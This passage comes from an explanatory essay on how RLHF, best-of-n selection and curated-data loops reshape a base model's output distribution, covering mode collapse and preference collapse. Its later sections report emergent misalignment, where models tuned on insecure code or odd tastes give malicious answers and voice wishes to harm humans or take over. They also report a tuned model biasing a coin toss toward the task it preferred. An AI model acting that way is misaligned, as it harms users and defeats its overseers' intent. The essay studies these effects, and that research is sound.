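Best-of-n sampling has the same effect if artefacts score higher than everything else, because an artefact wins whenever the batch contains one. If 1% of drafts are artefacts, that happens half the time at n = 69 and 63% of the time at n = 100. With a pass/fail filter, the limit of 1/Z applies to artefacts too, so here too stronger selection lets rarer artefacts dominate the result. An artefact that appears in one draft in a million can make up at most 2.2% of the accepted texts at 10 nats, but it could make up all of them at 30.

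A filter can also remove artefacts. If artefacts make up 1% of drafts and raters accept them a hundredth as often as ordinary drafts, their share falls to about 0.01%. Hubinger and colleagues think some narrowing by RLHF might even help a developer who wants to predict humans, because base models also write things no human would say. That depends on whether the raters can recognise the artefacts. They will catch broken grammar, but they may mistake a fabricated source with a plausible title for good scholarship.

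### Repeated rounds

Developers usually select more than once. Repeating the same filter changes the distribution further only if the rule is graded rather than all-or-nothing. After k rounds, the distribution is p·a^k, rescaled, and it concentrates on the editor's favourites as k grows. With the exponential rule, k rounds have the same effect as dividing β by k. In the example with answers A, B and C, four rounds at β = 1 would have the same effect as one round at β = 0.25, and C would rise from 21% to 91% of the outputs.

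One reader of Hubinger and colleagues' essay asked whether the KL penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning is so weak that training resembles Bayesian updating on a dataset in which each example appears 50 times. This would raise a, the probability that the editor keeps a draft, to the 50th power. A draft that the editor keeps half the time would then lose a factor of about 10^15 relative to one that the editor always keeps. The figure of 50 was only an illustration, but it shows why the formula can still hold under a weak penalty even when the population it describes doesn't exist.

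Rounds of best-of-n sampling also compound. Let u be the share of the original model's drafts that fall below a given score. If ties are rare, the chance that the best of n drafts falls below that score is u^n. If the model learns this distribution perfectly, a second round changes the chance to u^(n²), so k rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-n^k. Five rounds at n = 4 are therefore equivalent to taking the best of 1,024 drafts from the original model, although the developer draws only 20 drafts per prompt.

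The divergence follows from the same description. The winner of n drafts has density n·u^(n−1), and the average of log u under this density is −1/n, so

KL(best-of-n‖base) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the base model is given by log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.93 for n = 1,024. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a tighter estimate for cases where individual outputs have a sizeable probability. If the base model already gives the highest-scoring answer half the time, the divergence is only 0.69 nats even for n = 1,024. The formula is nearly exact on open-ended prompts, where two drafts are rarely identical.

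### Loops of curated data

Selection can repeat without any developer planning it. The image generator Midjourney gives users four pictures for each request, and they enlarge their favourite. The JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged pictures, and later models may learn from them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse such loops in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They assume that a user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the reward, and that the next model learns the distribution of the picks with log loss.

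One round can multiply an output's probability by at most K. If K is very large, t rounds give the same distribution as RLHF with β = 1/t, although nobody computes a reward or a penalty. The average of e^r rises in every round by an amount proportional to the variance of e^r, so the distribution stops changing only when all remaining outputs have the same reward. If the original model gave the highest-reward outputs some positive probability, the loop converges to the original distribution restricted to those outputs.

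The limit of a long loop is itself a filtered distribution, and we can name its filter in advance as "has the highest reward". The filtering view therefore still holds mathematically. But as the loop continues, the number of drafts needed for each text kept rises to the inverse of the probability that the original model gave to its best outputs. That number may be astronomically large.

Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, nearly all the images became aeroplanes within ten rounds. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whatever class it assigned. This reward favours no class by design, but the class proportions still drifted apart because the classifier is more confident about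 some classes than others. Someone who assumed the filter selected only for clear pictures would therefore have mispredicted the mix of classes.

Mixing in real data limits how far the model can drift from the real distribution. Suppose each round trains on five parts real data and one part curated outputs, and users choose each curated output from four. If no output is currently more than R times as common as in the real data, then after the next round none is more than 5/6 + (1/6)·4·R times as common. If the model starts from the real distribution, R therefore never exceeds 2.5, however many rounds follow. Ferbach and colleagues prove that such a limit exists whenever users choose among K outputs and the curated share is below 1/K. This limit is also the best argument that a repeatedly selected model predicts people, because an editor could produce the same output frequencies by keeping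 two in every five real texts. In the experiment on images, training on two parts real data to one part curated kept the classes roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a small amount of real data didn't protect a training loop against people who chose outputs to corrupt it. The theorem assumes that users' tastes are fixed, but people may come to like what they often see.

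Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' preferences move slightly towards the model's output after every round. Without real data, any kind of output with a large enough head start takes over completely. On CIFAR-10, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the images to more than 95% in 20 rounds when users initially preferred them, and the model drifted towards cats when users initially preferred cats. When 90% of the training data was real, the proportions stayed close to equal in both cases.

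Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough real data, training reaches the same outcome from every starting point. But at the sharpness of choice they used, the proof's condition holds only if curated outputs make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data, whereas their experiment used one part in ten. The proof uses worst-case constants, so the experiment is better evidence that a realistic mixture can work, though it consists mostly of single runs on images.

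Real data can also steer the loop towards proportions that someone has chosen. Wei and colleagues wanted four of the ten classes to keep at least 8% of the images each. When real images made up half the data and were spread equally across the classes, the four ended with between 5.9% and 7.7% each. When real images made up only a third of the data but were weighted towards those four classes, they ended with between 8.4% and 11.3% each. The resulting images reflect both the designer's weights and the users' tastes, neither of which matches the frequencies in any collection of photographs.

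The objection about invented filters applies again when users' tastes drift. After 20 rounds, how users choose depends on what the model has shown them, so nobody could have written down their selection rule before training without first predicting the model's outputs.

### A model that predicts its own future outputs

A model in such a loop may learn that the text it has to predict comes partly from itself. Suppose human authors use two spellings of a word equally often, and readers prefer the more familiar one. If a share x of the model's drafts use the first spelling, the readers keep those drafts at rate x and the others at rate 1 − x. The next training set is 80% kept drafts and 20% human text. A prediction x will then turn out to be exactly right if

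x = 0.1 + 0.8·x²/(x² + (1 − x)²).

This equation has three solutions, at 11%, 50% and 89%. The middle one is unstable, so a model that starts at 55% drifts up to 89%, and one that starts at 45% drifts down to 11%. Each model predicts its training data perfectly, but the human authors are the same in both cases and don't determine which result occurs. If kept drafts make up at most half of the data, only the 50% solution remains.

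Hubinger and colleagues expect this kind of trouble whenever developers train a predictor on its own outputs. The predictor becomes more likely to predict AI systems instead of people, and if it predicts itself, several self-fulfilling answers may be available. They discuss imitative amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it up and giving the parts to the current model, and the next model learns to imitate the combined answer. They accept that a model which predicts the end result of this process only gets there sooner, provided that it does predict that result and the early predictions don't change it. In theory, only one end result is possible if the person always splits questions into strictly simpler ones, without loops, but people may not always manage this.

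Hubinger and colleagues say such a process could become unsafe if, for example, early models choose among the self-fulfilling answers by how predictable each one makes the world. In the spelling example, an accurate model's average loss on the choice of spelling is 0.69 nats at 50% and 0.35 at 89%. As with the shopping list and the poem, log loss on a fixed text does not reward a model for favoring the more predictable result. In a loop, however, the model's predictions change the text, so a developer who keeps whichever version has the lowest loss on its own round's data would be selecting for predictability.

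## Whether trained networks match the filtered distribution

If training reached its optimum, it would produce the filtered distribution or, with reinforcement learning, the reweighted target. To check whether a real network matches the relevant distribution, a researcher needs the base model's probabilities, the acceptance rule or reward, and samples from the tuned model. Some of the early reports that tuned language models had lost variety came from users of OpenAI's models. They could show from token probabilities that outputs had narrowed, but without access to the raters' verdicts they couldn't tell whether the filter explained it.

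### The case of text-davinci-002

In 2022 a researcher at Conjecture, an AI safety company, compared text-davinci-002 with an older OpenAI model called davinci. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there is no one answer to this question, and it often gave individual tokens a probability above 99%. When the researcher rewrote part of the reply and let the model continue, it usually worked the change into the sentence and then ended much as before, saying that each individual has to decide. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the output became nonsense, and no other sensible answer had become common by then.

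text-davinci-002's "random" numbers were also skewed. When asked for an integer up to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. text-davinci-002 strongly favoured one number, usually 97, 33 or 42, giving it a probability between about 10% and 70% depending on the wording. It still favoured one number when the prompt said that the number came from a fair die. But when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter session, its distribution was more uniform than davinci's.

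Filtering base-model drafts is a poor explanation for these numbers. If a base model gave all 101 integers from 0 to 100 the same probability, raters would have to accept the favourite 11 times as often as any other number to raise it to 10%, and about 230 times as often to raise it to 70%. A rater who sees one number at a time has no reason to do that. More likely, the drafts were already skewed before filtering, or the skew spread from other kinds of question on which raters did prefer one answer.

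The researcher attributed the narrowing to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and many others assumed the same for months. OpenAI then disclosed that it had trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME. This method is ordinary fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Jan Leike of OpenAI later added that the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few, if any, from base models.

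The case therefore shows that a model can have very narrow outputs even if its last stage of training was not reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning played no part, because OpenAI may have used it on the models that wrote the samples. Training on those samples with log loss would then have reproduced the models' biases. If those models answered 97 half the time and labellers accepted every number equally often, a perfect predictor of the accepted samples would also answer 97 half the time. text-davinci-002 could have matched its own training data exactly while being far from the filtered distribution of any base model. Nobody outside OpenAI had the samples and ratings needed to check. The 2022 comparison also used davinci as the starting point, but text-davinci-002 apparently descended from code-davinci-002, although davinci and code-davinci-002 usually gave similar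 random numbers.

### Three OpenAI models compared

In 2023 other researchers at Conjecture compared the base model code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They gave the models four prompts that called for a random number: two questions, a Python session and a Unix shell session. They measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities for each prompt and found that the base model's was not consistently higher. On the question that text-davinci-002 answered with 97, text-davinci-003 did not show the same collapse. On a further prompt the base model had the lowest entropy, though the researchers considered this result weak because text-davinci-002 hadn't answered with a number in the range.

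They also rechecked a story from the 2022 report in which an AI system's lawyer kept walking out soon after the start. Someone left in six of davinci's ten continuations of the story, so tuning was not needed to explain that ending. But they had set the temperature to 0.3, which reduces variety in any model.

The researchers knew of no strong argument that reinforcement learning causes more mode collapse than fine-tuning does. They suggested that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning might even preserve variety, because two distributions with a small KL divergence can't differ much in entropy, but they didn't claim that this limit was tight enough to matter in practice.

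One critic objected that entropy at a single token can fail to reflect the differences readers notice. Suppose a story has four equally likely endings, and the writer also chooses between two equally good synonyms at 100 places. The synonyms contribute 69 nats of entropy and the endings only 1.4. A model that always chose the same ending would lose 2% of its entropy, but readers would notice the repetition. The researchers had tried to compare whole completions using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, but gave up because the method placed similar completions far apart.

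These measurements are evidence against blaming reinforcement learning in particular, but they come from a few prompts and one family of models. They also don't show whether any of the models matched a filtered distribution, because a filter can raise entropy as well as lower it. For example, if a base model answered 42 half the time and raters rejected every 42, the accepted numbers would be more varied than the drafts.

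### The wedding parties

The OpenAI model trained on positive sentiment, which steered every story towards a wedding party, had a much simpler reward. Christiano thought the program scoring sentiment was weak and was probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events. The score also did not depend on the prompt, so the same ending scored best every time, at least for the fiction prompts the researchers tried. In contrast, text-davinci-002 had several stock answers for different kinds of question, which Christiano attributed to its labellers judging how well each answer met the request.

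The exact target of reinforcement learning could easily contain this many weddings. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the base model's stories ends in a wedding and scores 0.99, while all the others score 0.90. Weddings make up 90% of the target when

exp(0.09/β) = 9 × 9,999,

which gives a β of about 0.008. With a penalty that weak, a model that matched its target perfectly would end nine stories in ten with a wedding. The narrowing to one subject could therefore be exactly what the reward and penalty implied. The target would still contain many different weddings, however, since stories with equal scores keep the relative frequencies they had in the base model. If the tuned model had described the same wedding each time, that would suggest it had gone beyond its target, unless the scoring program also preferred that particular wedding.

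### Proposed causes

The most common explanation is that reinforcement learning minimises the mode-seeking order of the KL divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this explanation but adds that the same order helps a model move towards the new task without disturbing its existing abilities, whereas fine-tuning on outside data can pull probability away from them.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that this explanation applies only when the model can't represent the target. When they fitted a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, one order of KL put the curve on one peak and the other spread it across both. Both orders reproduced the two peaks when they fitted a distribution with a separate adjustable probability for each value. Large networks lie between these cases,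 so the order of KL matters to the extent that they can't match the target.

A second explanation is that the reward scores one answer at a time. Christiano noted that people's preferences depend on the whole set of outputs, since nobody wants the same joke every day. A score for a single prompt and answer can't capture this. He expected such training could still reach a sensible randomised strategy in the limit, but might need orders of magnitude more labels.

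*UpSkill* (2026) gives an example with a yes-or-no question on which a model puts 70% on "Yes" and 30% on "No". Log loss would leave these probabilities alone if they were accurate, while GRPO would push "Yes" towards 100%. Answering "Yes" every time is right 70% of the time, and answering in proportion is right only 58% of the time. One round of fine-tuning on the answers that turned out to be correct would give

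0.7 × 0.7/(0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 84%.

Reinforcement learning therefore goes beyond what a single round of filtering implies here, although repeated rounds would approach the same result.

Raters' tastes may also be responsible. Many users noticed that ChatGPT wrote rhyming quatrains whatever kind of poem they requested, and one proposed explanation is that untrained raters find rhyme easy to judge. Sawicki and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they gave OpenAI's models 17 poems by Walt Whitman, who didn't rhyme, only about a quarter of the resulting poems departed from the rhymed style. In another test, more than 90% of 1,008 jokes by ChatGPT were repeats of the same 25. If raters prefer rhyme, rhymed poems would be more common in the filtered distribution for an ordinary request. But when the user asks for unrhymed verse, a rater who checks the request would reject rhymed poems.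 If a model still rhymes, its training has gone beyond what a sensible filter would do, or the rhyming has spread from prompts where it was welcome.

*Generative AI mode collapse* notes that such habits also spread between models, because developers train on text that ChatGPT wrote. A model trained without human feedback can therefore be just as narrow. Comparing a recent base model with its tuned version may understate the effect of tuning, because the base model may already have learned the narrow style from its corpus.

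The simplest cause of mode collapse is a weak KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equally likely answers more than 10^43 times as probable as the other in the exact target. The less likely answer will never appear in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that the optimum under a KL penalty gives every output some probability, but its conclusion that such a penalty prevents mode collapse holds only if the penalty is strong enough.

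The learning rule itself may contribute to the narrowing. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* argues that a policy should receive only a finite amount of reinforcement, which stops once its predictions of future reward are consistent. Its alternative rule has this property in a simple setting where a table stores a value for each action. This setting is much simpler than a language model, and the argument doesn't show how much of the narrowing in real models comes from the usual rule.

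### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a prompt with two answers, where 51% of people prefer the first. They want a tuned model to give the first answer 51% of the time, but without a penalty, a model that maximises reward would give it every time. They call this complete disregard of the minority "preference collapse", and show that it can also occur in the limit with a KL penalty.

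Reward models usually assume that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability e^r₁/(e^r₁ + e^r₂). A preference of 51% then corresponds to a difference in reward of 0.04. Under a KL penalty, the exact target multiplies the base model's odds by exp(0.04/β), with these results:

| β | Share of the first answer if the base model gives it 50% | Share if the base model gives it 20% |
|---|---|---|
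| 1 | 51% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 93% |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Only one of these eight targets matches what people prefer. A strong penalty preserves the base model's bias, and a weak one turns a tiny majority into near unanimity. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that this happens even with a perfect reward model, and that stopping training early can't fully remove the bias because the target is biased. The filter therefore implies preference collapse, and a model that shows it may predict accepted drafts very well without predicting how people's preferences are divided.

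Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy. The ideal model then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, which is 51% for the first answer regardless of the base model's probabilities. Applied to all possible strings of tokens, this would also give probability to a vast number of meaningless ones, so Xiao and colleagues restrict the method to responses that resemble natural language. They trained two open models with it and measured the KL divergence between each tuned model and the preferences encoded in the reward model. Both came closer to those preferences than they did with standard training, but were still far from matching them. The divergence was 1.57 instead of 2.23 for Llama-2-7B, and 0.68 instead of 1.16 for the smaller OPT-1.3B.

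### Trained models against the exact target

A proper test compares a trained model with a target that the researcher can calculate. Dymetman did this with texts of three tokens, each of which could be 0, 1 or 2. A text passed if its first and last tokens were the same, so 9 of the 27 possible texts passed, and the base model generated a passing text 35% of the time. The tuned model generated each token using only the previous one. It couldn't represent the filtered distribution because it had no access to the first token when it generated the last.

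Dymetman trained this model with exact gradients, so chance did not affect the results. At β = 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could write by repeating the previous token. At β = 0.1, 000 alone accounted for 97%. With the weakest penalties, the model's entropy was about 0.04 nats, compared with 2.0 for the filtered distribution, so training narrowed its outputs much more than the filter alone would have. Its total variation distance from the filtered distribution (the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any set of texts) was 0.67, although a model with the same limited memory could have come within about 0.37.

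The objective explains the loss of variety, because a gain of one percentage point in the pass rate offsets 0.01/β nats of divergence from the base model. At a small β such as 0.001, that is 10 nats, more than enough to offset the divergence from discarding nearly all the variety. A limited model can raise its pass rate most easily by memorising a few safe answers. Dymetman also calculated which model of this kind has the smallest KL(filtered distribution‖model). That model keeps much more variety, but only 39% of its texts pass. A developer who needs correct answers would be unlikely to choose it, so in this example the loss of variety was partly a consequence of achieving a high pass rate.

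GX-Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They asked it for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Because the rewards were equal, the exact target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s at any strength of penalty. They trained the model several times with different penalties and random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, it ended up giving only one of the two answers. Most runs settled on 1, which the base model preferred.

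GX-Chen and colleagues present mode collapse as a natural result of solving the reinforcement learning problem correctly. The formula for the exact target supports this when rewards are unequal and the penalty is weak. When rewards are equal, it implies only that a correct answer that was rare in the base model stays rare relative to the others. They count this as a failure because they want all good answers to be common, but a predictor of accepted drafts should keep rare answers rare. The formula doesn't explain why an answer with a sizeable share in the base model should disappear. And when a run settles on the less common answer, it has moved in a direction the target rules out. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training overshoots its target than that the target is narrow.

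The proof-writing experiment by Kruszewski and colleagues gives a less exact comparison on a harder task. By 16 attempts per problem, the starting model had overtaken the model trained by GRPO without a penalty. On one problem examined closely, the GRPO model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. The filtered distribution would have an even chance of producing this result only if one proof made up about 96% of the starting model's correct drafts. That is possible for a very short proof, but filtering can't explain why the GRPO model could no longer solve some problems that the starting model could.

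They also trained a GRPO model with a penalty of β = 0.1, which preserved more of the hard problems but improved fewer of the others. This penalty should barely reduce accuracy in the exact target, which keeps only about one in 22,000 failing drafts. Even on a problem that the starting model solves 1% of the time, more than 99% of the target's proofs are correct. The trade-off between accuracy and coverage must therefore come from training that stops short of the optimum or from the limits of the network.

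### Training towards a chosen distribution

Kruszewski and colleagues' own method rewards a correct proof according to how its current probability compares with its probability in the filtered distribution. If π is the first and q the second, the reward is proportional to

(q/π)^(1−α) − 1,

where α is a setting between 0 and 1. At α = 0.25, a correct proof that is half as common as it should be earns 0.68, and one that is twice as common as it should be earns −0.41. Training thus has a reason to restore neglected proofs. At α = 0.999, both earn almost exactly zero and a wrong proof earns −1, so only correctness matters. In the experiments, the model trained at 0.999 behaved much like the one trained by GRPO, while the one at 0.25 had the wide coverage reported earlier.

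These results don't show whether the divergence changes the best result the network can represent or only the path that training takes. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during training, but leave that experiment for later work. The path would matter if the final model kept more variety than one trained at a high α from the start.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) keeps the ordinary reward but reverses the KL penalty, which then grows when the tuned model gives too little probability to anything the base model would write. In effect, the tuned model keeps training on the base model's answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this penalty has a different optimum from the usual one. For example, if the base model passes 10% of the time and the penalty's weight β is 0.1, the optimum passes 91% of the time with the reversed penalty and 99.96% with the usual one. With a pass/fail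 reward, both optima keep the base model's proportions among correct answers, so any extra variety among those answers must come from how training approaches the optimum.

Other methods aim for a more varied distribution than the filtered one. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adding a small bonus to correct answers that the base model seldom writes. If the base model answers 1 four times as often as 2 and β is 0.01, the bonus for answering 2 is 0.01 × log 4, or 0.014. This makes the two answers equally common in the exact target. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, the model learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often in many of the runs with the bonus.

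They also tested the bonus on open-ended questions with a smaller model. The base model produced an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer to each question, GRPO 3.96, and the two versions of the new method 4.14 and 4.62. The standard errors are about 0.25, so GRPO caused no clear loss of variety by this measure. Mode collapse is evidently more severe on some tasks than others, even with the same training method.

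*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces mode collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The paper's method divides each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing that outcome. If two correct outcomes each have a reward of 1 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their rewards become 1.25 and 5, so training favours the rarer one until both are equally common. In general, each outcome's probability becomes proportional to its original reward. This prevents collapse without a penalty, but it also erases the base model's proportions. If people write one correct answer a hundred times as often as another, a model that gives each half the time will predict accepted drafts poorly, despite its variety.

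*MaD-RL* (2026) lets the developer specify the target distribution. In one version, an answer's reward is its target probability divided by its current probability, minus 1. Suppose the target is an even split between heads and tails, and the model outputs heads 80% of the time. Heads then gets a reward of −0.375 and tails gets 1.5. When the model reaches the even split, both rewards are zero and no longer change the model. This method avoids the problem Christiano described because the reward depends on the model's whole distribution. However, it requires a target distribution that somebody can write down, which is much harder for essays than for coin flips.

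For problems with a checker, *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) treats the filtered distribution, meaning the current model's own correct answers, as the ideal training distribution and measures the KL divergence of other correct data from it. If the model would write a textbook's solution word for word in only one of a billion correct answers, training on that solution alone is 20.7 nats from the ideal. In the paper's method, the model instead gets the opening of the solution and writes the rest, with a fallback that keeps every training example correct. This keeps the training data closer to the filtered distribution on problems the model rarely solves unaided, but the trained model must still be measured to find out whether it matches that distribution.

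## Whether fine-tuned models behave as if they had inferred an author

A researcher can compare a tuned model with its exact target only on prompts that have a filter and a supply of drafts. On other prompts, a researcher can examine how the model generalises. If fine-tuning works like conditioning, the accepted texts are evidence about who wrote them, and a model tuned on a narrow set of texts should behave elsewhere as their likely author would. If fine-tuning instead installs local habits, the new behaviour should appear only on prompts that resemble the training prompts.

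### The mixture of speakers

In 2022, when people were trying to explain the narrow outputs of text-davinci-002, Tan Zhi-Xuan suggested treating a language model as a mixture of conversational agents. Such a model samples a goal for the conversation and then chooses words that serve it. Human feedback narrows the range of goals to those that fit the ratings. Tan Zhi-Xuan thought a single score for "goodness" could narrow the range drastically. They expected less mode collapse if raters answered separate questions about whether a text was interesting, helpful or accurate.

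Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, extended this idea by arguing that a base model has to infer from each prompt which of many writers it is imitating. On this view, a tuned model always imitates the same writer, a composite of all the raters. It is therefore certain who is speaking but can remain uncertain about events the speaker observes, such as a coin toss. Gwern thought this explained why tuning left the model's output mostly unchanged for text that doesn't depend on the speaker, such as a Python session.

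As a remedy, Gwern proposed labeling each answer with the number of the rater who gave it. Suppose 100 raters are each asked for a number from 1 to 10 and answer by rolling a ten-sided die. The training data contains no answer from rater 101, so a model asked to answer as that rater should spread its probability over all ten numbers.

Another commenter replied that the tuned model still simulates a world, but one slightly different from ours, where evasive answers are much more common. If someone inserts a sentence that doesn't belong in that world, the model returns to what is normal there, even if it has to end the story. The commenter found the skewed random numbers hardest to explain this way, and wondered whether the idea explained too much. The idea does explain too much unless someone describes the world in advance, because we can imagine a world in which almost any habit is normal.

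All three accounts can be written as one formula. If s stands for a possible author, the base model's prediction is

p(y|x) = Σ P(s|x)·p(y|x,s), summed over all s.

Conditioning on a set of accepted texts multiplies each author's weight by the probability that the author would write them, then rescales the weights. Suppose a base model's distribution over people who answer coding questions includes three kinds of author, and the training examples all contain undisclosed security holes.

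| Author | Weight before tuning | Chance of writing such code | Weight after one example | Weight after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 95% | 2% | 48.7% | under 0.001% |
| Careless | 4% | 30% | 30.8% | 2.9% |
| Malicious | 1% | 80% | 20.5% | 97.1% |

If the fine-tuned model behaves as if it had inferred a malicious author, then after five examples it should answer questions about history or marriage as that author would. If tuning only gives it a habit of writing insecure code, its other answers should stay the same.

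### Narrow data with wide effects

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing insecure code. The models then behaved badly on general prompts too, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not occur when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but framed as educational.

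According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model tuned in this way may express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. A habit confined to code can't explain that, but a broader one could, such as doing the opposite of what earlier safety training rewarded. The model wouldn't need to represent an author to have such a habit.

Another example from Marks and colleagues is harder to explain by reversed safety training. After training to use archaic names for birds, a model stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the late nineteenth century. The two behaviours have no wording in common and neither is harmful, but a writer from that period would show both. They also describe a model trained on many paraphrases of a sentence saying that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the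 model wrote in German. Its training contained no demonstrations of this, so it can't have been repeating a practised response.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found emergent misalignment after training on harmless data. They trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions, while a control model trained on popular tastes did not. They suggest that the model nonetheless treats the data as a sign of malign intent. An internet troll might plausibly write both kinds of answer, but few people would have named that author before seeing the result. Choosing an author afterwards to explain the result has the same weakness as choosing a filter to fit a finished model.

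### When the prompt explains the behaviour

If models infer an author, an innocent explanation for the training texts should change what they learn. Inoculation prompting tests this by adding an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then removing it for testing. Tan and colleagues first tried it with answers to school mathematics problems, rewritten in Spanish and in all capitals. Without the added instruction, tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the tuned model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

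They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. In each case, the models gave far fewer misaligned answers. For insecure code, a prompt mentioning subtle errors in the code also worked, but a closely matched prompt that did not mention them failed.

Marks and colleagues explain this as a change in what the data imply about the assistant. Insecure code is evidence of malice if the assistant wrote it unasked, but of obedience if the user requested it. Tan and colleagues suggest that a prompt asking for the trait makes the training text less surprising, so training changes the model less. This explanation doesn't require the model to infer an author. Under log loss, the gradient on the target token's raw score is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability. If a model has a 0.1% chance of starting its answer in Spanish normally and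 a 99% chance when told to, the instruction makes that gradient about 100 times smaller.

In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues report a result that fits this mechanism well. They rewarded answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the models became almost as playful as with neutral prompts, but hardly any briefer. In some cases, an instruction produced more of a trait than the training favoured, and training was then predicted to reduce that trait. For example, if a model told to be brief writes ten words and the training answers have thirty, training teaches it to write more.

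Most of these results therefore fit both predictions. The data on unpopular tastes separate them better, because calling an assistant evil probably would not make a fondness for recorder solos much less surprising. Yet the instruction greatly reduced misalignment. The tuned models still expressed the unpopular tastes when the instruction was absent, so training had taught the tastes as usual, while the instruction had mostly prevented the inference from tastes to malice.

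Even so, exact Bayesian inference describes the models' behavior poorly. Suppose an honest author asked for insecure code writes it 90% of the time, and a malicious author 95%. One example hardly distinguishes them, but 100 independent examples multiply the odds of malice by about 220. With thousands of examples, exact inference would make a malicious author almost certain despite the innocent explanation, unless the honest author were at least as likely as the malicious one to comply.

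The inoculated traits also remained easy to bring out. A short prompt about the security of the code the model writes could still produce broad misalignment, even though the prompt didn't ask for bad behaviour and Tan and colleagues hadn't used it in training. Inoculation seems to tie the character to certain contexts without removing it.

### Anthropic's persona selection account

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, generalize from these observations. In their account, a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pre-training. Further training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves. To predict the effect of training on answer y to prompt x, they ask "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

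They support the account with studies of models' internal activity. In GPT-4o models with emergent misalignment, researchers found an internal feature that they could adjust to strengthen or suppress the misalignment. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Other researchers found that traits such as sycophancy correspond to the same directions in a model's activations whether a prompt or fine-tuning produced them. This is better evidence for an inferred character than behaviour alone, because it connects the tuned model to representations that existed before tuning. But Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look more favourable than it is.

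They consider the strict claim that fine-tuning is conditioning "somewhat too strong". One reason is an experiment in which they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue the user's message instead of replying to it. In the message, a coin toss decided whether the task would be a dice problem (heads) or a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails), and the text stopped just before the result. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants with other tasks, and with heads and tails exchanged, the tuned model favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The base model usually gave each outcome about 50%.

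Knowing who will answer a message does not help predict how a coin lands. The look-ahead formula could produce this result if the filter had selected whole conversations and passed those containing "heads" 88 times as often. But developers normally select replies to a message that is already fixed, so the filter does not affect the coin. The result therefore counts against the view that the model is still a pure predictor of text conditioned on a helpful author.

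Marks and colleagues list several possible explanations. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into every speaker the model imitates. Such a leak would be an example of the uniform tilt that weakens porby's cancellation argument. Outside conversations, the tuned models otherwise still resemble base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the chat format, it continued the request as part of a data file for a programming notebook. Marks and colleagues also cite a comparison of base and tuned models in which under 1% of the internal features were specific to the tuned model.

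### What determines how far a behaviour spreads

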